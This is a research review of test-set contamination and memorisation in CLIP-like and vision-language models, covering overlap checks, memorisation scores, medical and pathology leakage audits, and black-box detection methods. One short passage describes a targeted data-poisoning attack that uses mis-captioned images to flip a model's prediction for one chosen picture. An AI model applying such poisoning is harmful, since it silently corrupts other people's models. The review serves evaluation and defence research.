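### Copies with a different label

A copy can also lower the score. Conflicting labels could explain why Kolesnikov and colleagues' model got most of the 879 duplicated ImageNet validation pictures wrong.

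Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) strongly support this explanation in *When does dough become a bagel?*. They found about 800 training pictures that exactly copied a validation picture, and in every case the two labels differed. The two searches may not have found exactly the same pictures, but the counts are close. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) write in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that duplicates make models look better than they are on certain classes. Copies with conflicting labels should instead make models look worse than they are.

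A web caption can be true and still conflict with a benchmark's label. ImageNet has separate classes for "tiger cat", a striped domestic cat, and "tiger", but Kisel and colleagues found many tigers under "tiger cat" in both the training and validation sets. An OpenCLIP model classified 23.8% of the "tiger cat" training pictures as tigers and only 6.9% as tiger cats. If one of the mislabelled validation pictures is also on a website with the caption "tiger", training on that copy would push CLIP towards the correct answer, which would be scored as wrong.

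ImageNet's labels should still agree with web captions more often than Country211's do. According to Kisel and colleagues, ImageNet's makers assigned labels automatically from the description or category at the image's source before crowd workers confirmed them. A leaked photograph that keeps its original text may therefore come with its class name. LAION's filter also removes pairs whose text and image match poorly, so the remaining captions are more likely to describe what the picture shows. Both points are inferences from how the datasets were built, and neither source measured how many leaked copies have a helpful caption.

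### Memorisation tests on CLIP-like models

If a copy is useful because of its caption, CLIP must be able to remember which caption belongs to a particular picture. Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024) tested this in *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models* by training pairs of CLIP models on separate sets of captioned images. They removed duplicates first, because a picture in both sets would hide memorisation.

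The test uses details that the caption leaves out. For example, one training picture from MS-COCO has a caption about several workers making dishes in a commercial kitchen, but the picture also shows an apron, a soda can and a ketchup bottle. The researchers gave captions like this to both models and retrieved the closest pictures from a third, public collection. If the model that was trained on the original picture retrieves pictures with more of the same objects than the other model does, it has remembered something beyond the caption.

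For models trained on 10 million pairs from LAION, the model that had seen a pair scored higher more often than it scored lower on both precision (the share of retrieved objects that were in the original picture) and recall (the share of the original's objects that were retrieved). The difference was 9.1% of all pairs for precision and 9.2% for recall. Without memorisation, both figures would be about zero. The effect was smaller in models trained on more data, up to 50 million pairs, and much stronger for a small group of pictures than for the rest.

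Hiding 30% of the words in each caption during training reduced the two figures to 3.4% and 3.8%, while zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 25.2% to 24.1%. The images did not change, so much of the memorisation depended on the exact wording of the captions.

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, measured memorisation more directly with a score called CLIPMem. They also trained two CLIP models, one with a group of 5,000 MS-COCO pairs and one without it. For each model, they calculated how well a picture matches its caption, m, as

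m = similarity of the picture to its caption − average similarity of the picture to unrelated captions − average similarity of the caption to unrelated pictures

CLIPMem is m for the model trained on the pair minus m for the other model. An easy pair gets a high m from both models, so its CLIPMem is low. The average CLIPMem for the 5,000 pairs was 0.438.

They then shuffled the captions of 500 of these pairs and trained again. The pairs with wrong captions had an average CLIPMem of 0.586, compared with 0.440 for the others. Part of this difference is built into the score, because a model that has never seen a wrong caption would not have learned to match it to the picture. Still, the result shows that CLIP can learn an arbitrary link between a picture and a sentence. CLIP could therefore memorize a leaked test picture more strongly if its caption is misleading than if it is accurate, and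 the misleading caption would push the model towards the wrong answer.

An attacker can change a model's zero-shot prediction for one chosen test picture by adding a small set of images with wrong captions to its training data. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes this attack, which leaves the model's other predictions normal.

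Correct captions can also teach CLIP specific facts. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) gave models several photographs of a person and a long list of possible names. From the names the models picked, the researchers could tell with very high accuracy whether that person's pictures had been in the training data. A model can learn to link a face to a name from many different photographs, so this is weaker evidence about whether it memorizes a single copied picture.

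### How often a copy has to recur

Neither Jayaraman and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues varied how many copies of a picture were in the training data. The closest evidence comes from repeated training on the same pairs. Jayaraman and colleagues normally trained for 200 passes, and stopping after 20 reduced memorisation without eliminating it. CLIP was trained for 32 passes, but on 40 times as many pairs, and memorisation should be weaker at that scale. Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues later found that open-source models typically memorise less overall than similar models trained on a subset of the same data.

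Repetition may not be necessary for memorisation. Wang and colleagues also trained a model on YFCC100M in a single pass, with no image-caption pair repeated, and difficult pictures and those with poor captions again had the highest memorisation scores.

Copies of a picture on different websites often have different captions, so training on them differs from training repeatedly on one image-caption pair. When Wang and colleagues alternated between five captions for each MS-COCO picture, the average CLIPMem memorisation score fell slightly, from 0.438 to 0.423. But with five captions, a leaked picture also has five chances to appear next to its class name, so several copies could raise the model's zero-shot accuracy on that picture even if it memorises each caption less.

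These experiments show that CLIP-like models can memorise particular image-caption pairs, and the attacks show that wrong captions can change a model's answer for a particular picture. Country211 may have gained so little because the captions left out the place, but that is still an inference. Radford and colleagues had the captions and the model's answers, so they could have tested it by comparing accuracy on copied photographs whose captions name the country with accuracy on the other copies. They would also have needed a model trained without the copies, because people may be more likely to name the place when they photograph famous landmarks, which are easier to locate anyway.

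## What an overlap check can and cannot establish

Researchers use overlap checks to argue for four different claims: that a particular test picture is in the training data, that the benchmark leaked, that the leak raised the score, and that the model generalises to new pictures. A benchmark can leak without the leak raising the score much. A fifth of Country211's pictures were in CLIP's training data, but CLIP's score on the benchmark hardly changed without them.

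### Four claims

A researcher can show that a particular picture is in the training data without running the model. This requires a hash match and a person to compare the two pictures, because perceptual hashes can match pictures of different objects on plain backgrounds.

A claim that a benchmark leaked needs an overlap rate, which is the share of the benchmark's pictures found in the training data, with estimates of missed copies and false matches. The source of the copies also matters, because a photograph from Flickr comes with its Flickr caption, while a crawler that collects the published benchmark may collect the answers too. A match alone can't distinguish these sources, but other traces can, such as the benchmark's file names or the red border around ObjectNet's pictures.

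A researcher can show that copies raised the score only by knowing how the model would have done without them. Testing generalisation requires pictures that differ from the training data in a stated way, such as photographs taken later, or drawings for a model that has seen only photographs. The retraining experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues provide evidence on both questions that a hash search cannot.

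| Claim | One confirmed match | No matches found | Same score without the flagged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| This picture is in the training data | Establishes it | Evidence against, if recall is high | No bearing |
| The benchmark leaked | Shows that one picture did | Evidence against, if recall is high | No bearing |
| Copies raised the score | Makes it possible | Makes a large effect unlikely, if recall is high | Some evidence against, but harder pictures can hide an effect |
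| The model generalises | No bearing | Removes one reason for doubt | Weakens one reason for doubt |

Suppose a check has a 60% chance of finding each copied picture. If a benchmark had four copied pictures, the check would miss them all 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴), so finding no matches makes four or more copies unlikely. If the chance were only 10%, the check would miss all the copies in a benchmark with 28 of them about 5% of the time. These figures assume that the misses are independent, which they would not be if websites had cropped every copy.

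An unchanged score, as in OpenAI's tests, supports the published score better than it rules out memorisation.

### Similar scans of different patients

In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) searched 1.85 million figures from medical articles for images from three medical visual question-answering benchmarks. They compared vectors from two versions of SigLIP, an image encoder similar to CLIP's. For each version, they set the similarity threshold so that only 1% of the figures in the collection matched another figure in it.

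One encoder flagged 19.8% of the pictures in SLAKE, a benchmark of X-rays and other scans, and the other, larger encoder flagged 4.2%. These rates correspond to 19 and 4 pictures, so SLAKE's English test set must have only 96. As a control, Xu and colleagues ran the same search for 2,000 paintings and 2,000 everyday photographs, and neither encoder flagged any. The control shows that the detector doesn't match medical figures to pictures of other things, but it doesn't show that the detector can tell two chest X-rays apart.

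Xu and colleagues then looked at all 20 pictures that either encoder had flagged. In 19 cases, the matched figure showed the same kind of scan from the same angle but of a different patient, and the remaining case was ambiguous. At most one picture in 96 is therefore a confirmed copy, although they judged the pairs themselves, without a radiologist. They describe the result as overlap between sources, meaning that SLAKE's scans resemble those in medical articles far more than the scans in VQA-RAD, another benchmark, do.

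To see whether this resemblance helped, Xu and colleagues measured the probability four models gave to the correct answers. Two models did slightly better on the 247 questions about flagged pictures than on the other 814, and two did slightly worse. They conclude that any advantage is too small to detect. That seems right for the four models together, but less certain for Qwen2.5-VL, which gave the correct answers about 30% more probability per token (a word or part of a word) on the flagged pictures. For BLIP-2, an older general model used as a control, the difference was 3%. Xu and colleagues give no error bars, and with about 20 flagged pictures the uncertainty must be large.

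### Slides from the same patients and hospitals

A copy search can also miss overlap that matters. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about digitised tissue slides in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*. Most of the public slides come from The Cancer Genome Atlas, whose barcodes identify the slide, the patient, and the hospital or other site that supplied the tissue. The researchers could therefore measure overlap by matching barcodes, without comparing images.

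The training set of the WSI-Bench collection includes 92.3% of the patients in one widely used test set, all the patients in the WSI-VQA test set, and 83.1% of the patients in WSI-Bench's own test set. WSI-VQA's training and test sets have no patients in common, but every site that supplied slides for the test set also supplied slides for the training set.

Two slides from one patient are different images, so a perceptual hash is unlikely to match them, but they still share the patient's disease, the laboratory's stain and the scanner. Zhang, Kang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vectors from two pathology encoders to test how much of this information the vectors contain. The classifiers identified the right patient for 14% and 20% of slides, 45 and 65 times the rate of guessing, and identified the site almost perfectly. A model could therefore answer some questions by recognising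 the patient or the laboratory.

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers tested one published model, WSI-LLaVA, on questions about patients who were and were not in its training data. The standard errors in the table are calculated from the published percentages and counts.

| Questions | Patients in training data | Other patients | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy | 71.8% of 78 | 64.3% of 14 | 7.5 points | 14 points |
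| Diagnosis | 64.8% of 233 | 61.4% of 44 | 3.4 points | 8 points |
| Uterine cancer | 67.4% of 190 | 61.1% of 36 | 6.3 points | 9 points |
| Uterine and colon cancer | 65.9% of 325 | 62.1% of 58 | 3.8 points | 7 points |

No single gap is distinguishable from zero. Zhang, Kang and colleagues rely on the agreement between the four rows, which they call independent, but the rows overlap. The combined group includes the uterine cancer questions. The 14 microscopy and 44 diagnosis questions about unseen patients add up to 58, which suggests that they are the combined group's 58 questions divided another way. Subtracting the uterine cancer questions from the combined group leaves colon cancer, where the model got 86 of 135 questions right for patients in the training data and 14 of 22 right for the others, which is 64% in both cases.

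The researchers also point out that the highest published accuracies come from models with the most overlap, but their own figures include exceptions. On SlideBench, PathGen-LLaVA scored 46.5% although its training data covered 94.3% of the test patients, while SlideChat scored 81.2% with no detected overlap. The overlap in patients and sites is beyond dispute because it is based on exact identifiers. It is plausible that this overlap inflates accuracy, but these data are not sufficient to show it.

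### Models with closed training data

Outsiders can't run any of these searches when a developer keeps its training data secret, as OpenAI has done with CLIP's. They can only look for signs of the test data in the model's behaviour. The best-known methods for doing this are for models that generate text, including those that answer questions about pictures. These methods don't transfer directly to CLIP, which generates no text and scores each class name separately.

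Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use the order of the questions. If a benchmark's order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the published file should find that order no more probable than a shuffled one. They divide the file into blocks and compute, for each,

s = log p(block in published order) − average log p(block in shuffled orders)

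A t-test then checks whether the average s is above zero. To evaluate the method, they trained a language model on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, each inserted between 1 and 100 times. The method detected all seven sets that appeared at least 10 times and none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

This method can detect only a leak of the benchmark file. It misses a few hundred test pictures that a crawler collected from separate websites, because they don't appear in the training data in the benchmark's order. The method also requires that the file have no order of its own, such as questions grouped by topic, and that the provider reveal the model's probabilities.

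Min-K%++ (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) scores one text at a time. For each token, it takes the log-probability the model gave it, subtracts the mean log-probability across all the tokens the model could have predicted there, and divides by the standard deviation. The text's score is the average of the lowest values, for example the lowest 20%. Texts from the training data tend to score higher because even their least predictable tokens are fairly predictable to a model trained on them.

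The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a text from the training data scores higher than a text from outside it, so guessing gives 50%. On a hard benchmark called MIMIR, Zhang, Sun and colleagues report between 52.4% and 58.7%, depending on model size. More recently, *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports that, for the largest model, Min-K%++ reached 81.5% on GitHub code but only 54.2% on general web pages and 55.1% on medical articles.

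Similar methods for models that take images as input have looked more successful than they were. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained a small image classifier on 300 images to separate the "seen" and "unseen" images in two standard test collections. The classifier beat most of the published methods without access to the models being tested. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025) likewise separated the two groups with an AUROC of 94.9% from visual features alone. The groups contained different kinds of images, and many of the methods were probably detecting that difference.

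MM-Detect, from *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (Song, Lai and colleagues, 2024), works on closed services because it needs only the model's answers. The model answers a multiple-choice question twice, with the correct option moved the second time. For captions, it has to guess a hidden key word, first in the original caption and then in a version translated into Chinese and back. A model that does worse on the altered version may have memorised the original.

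Song and colleagues tested their method on models they had contaminated on purpose. Adding 1,340 test questions from the ScienceQA benchmark to one model's training data raised its accuracy from 61.4% to about 70%. Moving the correct option then lowered its accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while the clean model's accuracy did not fall. The method works, but about two thirds of the improvement remained after the change, so a small drop can accompany a large benefit from contamination. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the method will miss a model that generalises well enough to answer the altered questions.

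Among the twelve models Song and colleagues examined, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 2.4 points on the ScienceQA test questions and 5.3 on the training questions, while GPT-4o lost nothing on either. They describe a loss of 0.2 points as minor leakage, but on 1,340 questions that is a difference of three answers, so the smaller drops mean little. In the caption test, two models lost more than 5 points, which counts as severe, even on Vintage, a recent dataset included because it was less likely to have leaked. Either Vintage had leaked after all or the drop has another cause, such as clumsy wording after the translation.

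### A control model in the medical audit

Xu and colleagues ran the order test and two methods based on Min-K%++ on their medical benchmarks, then repeated the tests on BLIP-2, a general model from 2023 with no documented training on medical questions. If a method also flagged BLIP-2, the method was probably detecting something other than leaked data.

Both Min-K%++ methods failed. The first compared each model's score on a question with the median score of the other models. Before BLIP-2 was included, it flagged CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision because they scored far above the median on 24% of SLAKE's questions. With BLIP-2 included, the figures were 19.2% for CheXagent, 19.6% for LLaVA-OneVision and 19.8% for BLIP-2. The second method looked for pairs of models for which the same questions were unusually easy. CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision had the same 25 easiest SLAKE questions, which Xu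 and colleagues first took as a sign of common training data, but BLIP-2 also had those 25.

The choice of models caused this. Two others in the group had low scores throughout SLAKE and pulled down the median, so every remaining model stood out on questions with short, predictable answers such as yes or no. The failure comes from comparing models within a small group and doesn't rule out other uses of Min-K%++.

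The order test did better. It flagged LLaVA-OneVision on PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, but it also flagged BLIP-2 there, probably because the published file groups questions from the same source. It flagged Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE and all five of the other models on a public copy of a fourth benchmark, OmniMedVQA, but did not flag BLIP-2 on either. Xu and colleagues treat the SLAKE and OmniMedVQA results as the strongest signs of leakage in their audit.

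These results also call for caution. Oren and colleagues rerun the model on each shuffled sequence, but Xu and colleagues write that they can draw new shuffles from one saved score per question without rerunning it. A test that reuses saved scores can detect only that questions with similar scores sit close together in the file, or that scores tend to rise or fall through the file. If the file groups easy questions together, a capable model could produce that pattern on a benchmark it had never seen, and a weaker model such as BLIP-2 might not.

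Xu and colleagues did not run MM-Detect, so how it would fare with the same control is unknown.

### Newly collected test pictures

Another approach is to test the model on pictures too new to be in its training data. Researchers at George Washington University did this for Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), the benchmark of 200 bird species. They collected two new sets, CUB-2019 and CUB-2023, from iNaturalist, a wildlife photo-sharing site. According to the university's *Comparative Study of CLIP's Zero-Shot Accuracy on CUB Dataset*, CUB-2019 may have been in CLIP's training data, but CUB-2023 was not. The second row of the table comes from the university's *Locating Images*.

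| Model | CUB | CUB-2019 | CUB-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 51.9% | 41.5% | 40.9% |
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION-400M | 56.4% | 45.1% | 44.1% |

Both models scored at least 10 points lower on the new sets than on CUB, as one would expect if they had memorised CUB. But each model did almost equally well on the two new sets, so it gained little or no advantage from CUB-2019 having been online before it was trained.

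*Locating Images* then describes a search for CUB's pictures in LAION-400M. To save time, the search covered only pictures whose captions named one of the species, and it compared perceptual hashes within each species. It found 166 pairs at a threshold of 10 bits, 541 at 12 and 1,234 below 15, but some pairs with close hashes looked quite different. CUB has 11,788 pictures. Even if all 1,234 pairs were real copies of different pictures, and OpenCLIP would otherwise have got every one of them wrong, they would explain 10.5 points, slightly less than the 11.3-point fall from CUB to CUB-2019. At 10 bits, the limit is 1.4 points. However, the search could have missed copies with other captions or dead links.

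Accuracy may be lower on the new pictures because they are harder. George Washington University's *Understanding Dataset Bias in CLIP* supports this explanation. In species such as the indigo bunting and the purple finch, males are much easier to recognise than females. Most of CUB's pictures of these species show males, while the new sets have more females and young birds, and accuracy on such a class fell by nearly half. The new sets also have more dark pictures, odd angles and distracting backgrounds. The author rightly declined to conclude that CUB was over-represented in CLIP's training data.

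Other new sets have the same problem. In *Elusive Images*, Anderson (2024) collected iCub, another set of iNaturalist pictures of CUB's species (16,876 in total), and found that the birds take up very different amounts of the frame than in CUB.

A control model would also help here. Suppose CLIP loses 11 points between CUB and CUB-2023, and a bird classifier whose training data contains neither set loses 7. The new set is then probably about 7 points harder, which leaves only 4 to explain. The comparison is rough, because the same pictures may not be difficult for both models, but it is much better than attributing all 11 points to memorisation.

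Once new test images are published, later training sets can also include them. *FungiTastic* (Picek, 2025) notes that the public keeps supplying newly labelled nature photographs, so species benchmarks could be renewed regularly. For pathology, Zhang, Kang and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers keep part of each test set private and have developers submit their models to an isolated server.

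### What a sound report states

The table sets out what a reader needs, with figures for an invented benchmark of 10,000 pictures.

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Detector | 64-bit pHash from the original library, with each test picture hashed both as it is and mirrored |
| Data searched | 380 million of 413 million pictures, because the other links were dead |
| Threshold | Up to 4 bits, fixed before anyone looked at the matches |
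| Flagged pictures | 250 |
| Reviewed sample | 100 flagged pictures, of which 90 were real copies |
| Recall | 60%, estimated from altered versions of the test pictures |
| Accuracy on flagged pictures | 80% (95% interval 75% to 85%) |
| Accuracy on the others | 75% (74% to 76%) |
| Accompanying text | 20 of the 90 confirmed copies had a caption that named the class |

These figures suggest that 225 of the flagged pictures are real copies and that the search missed another 150, for a true overlap rate of about 3.8%. Removing the flagged pictures would lower the score by 0.1 points. The model scored 5 points higher on them, but the interval for that gap runs from about 0 to 10, and most of the copies had captions that didn't give the answer. Without the intervals, this gap would look like firm evidence of memorisation.

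The report would be stronger if it included a control model's accuracy on the same two groups, as Sun and colleagues did in their test of JFT-300M. This would help show whether the flagged pictures are just easier.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues would also require developers to list the training data for every part of a model, including an image encoder that someone else trained. For medical benchmarks, they ask for overlap rates by patient and by site, and for separate accuracies on clean and overlapping cases. A company that keeps its training data secret could publish these figures without releasing any images.
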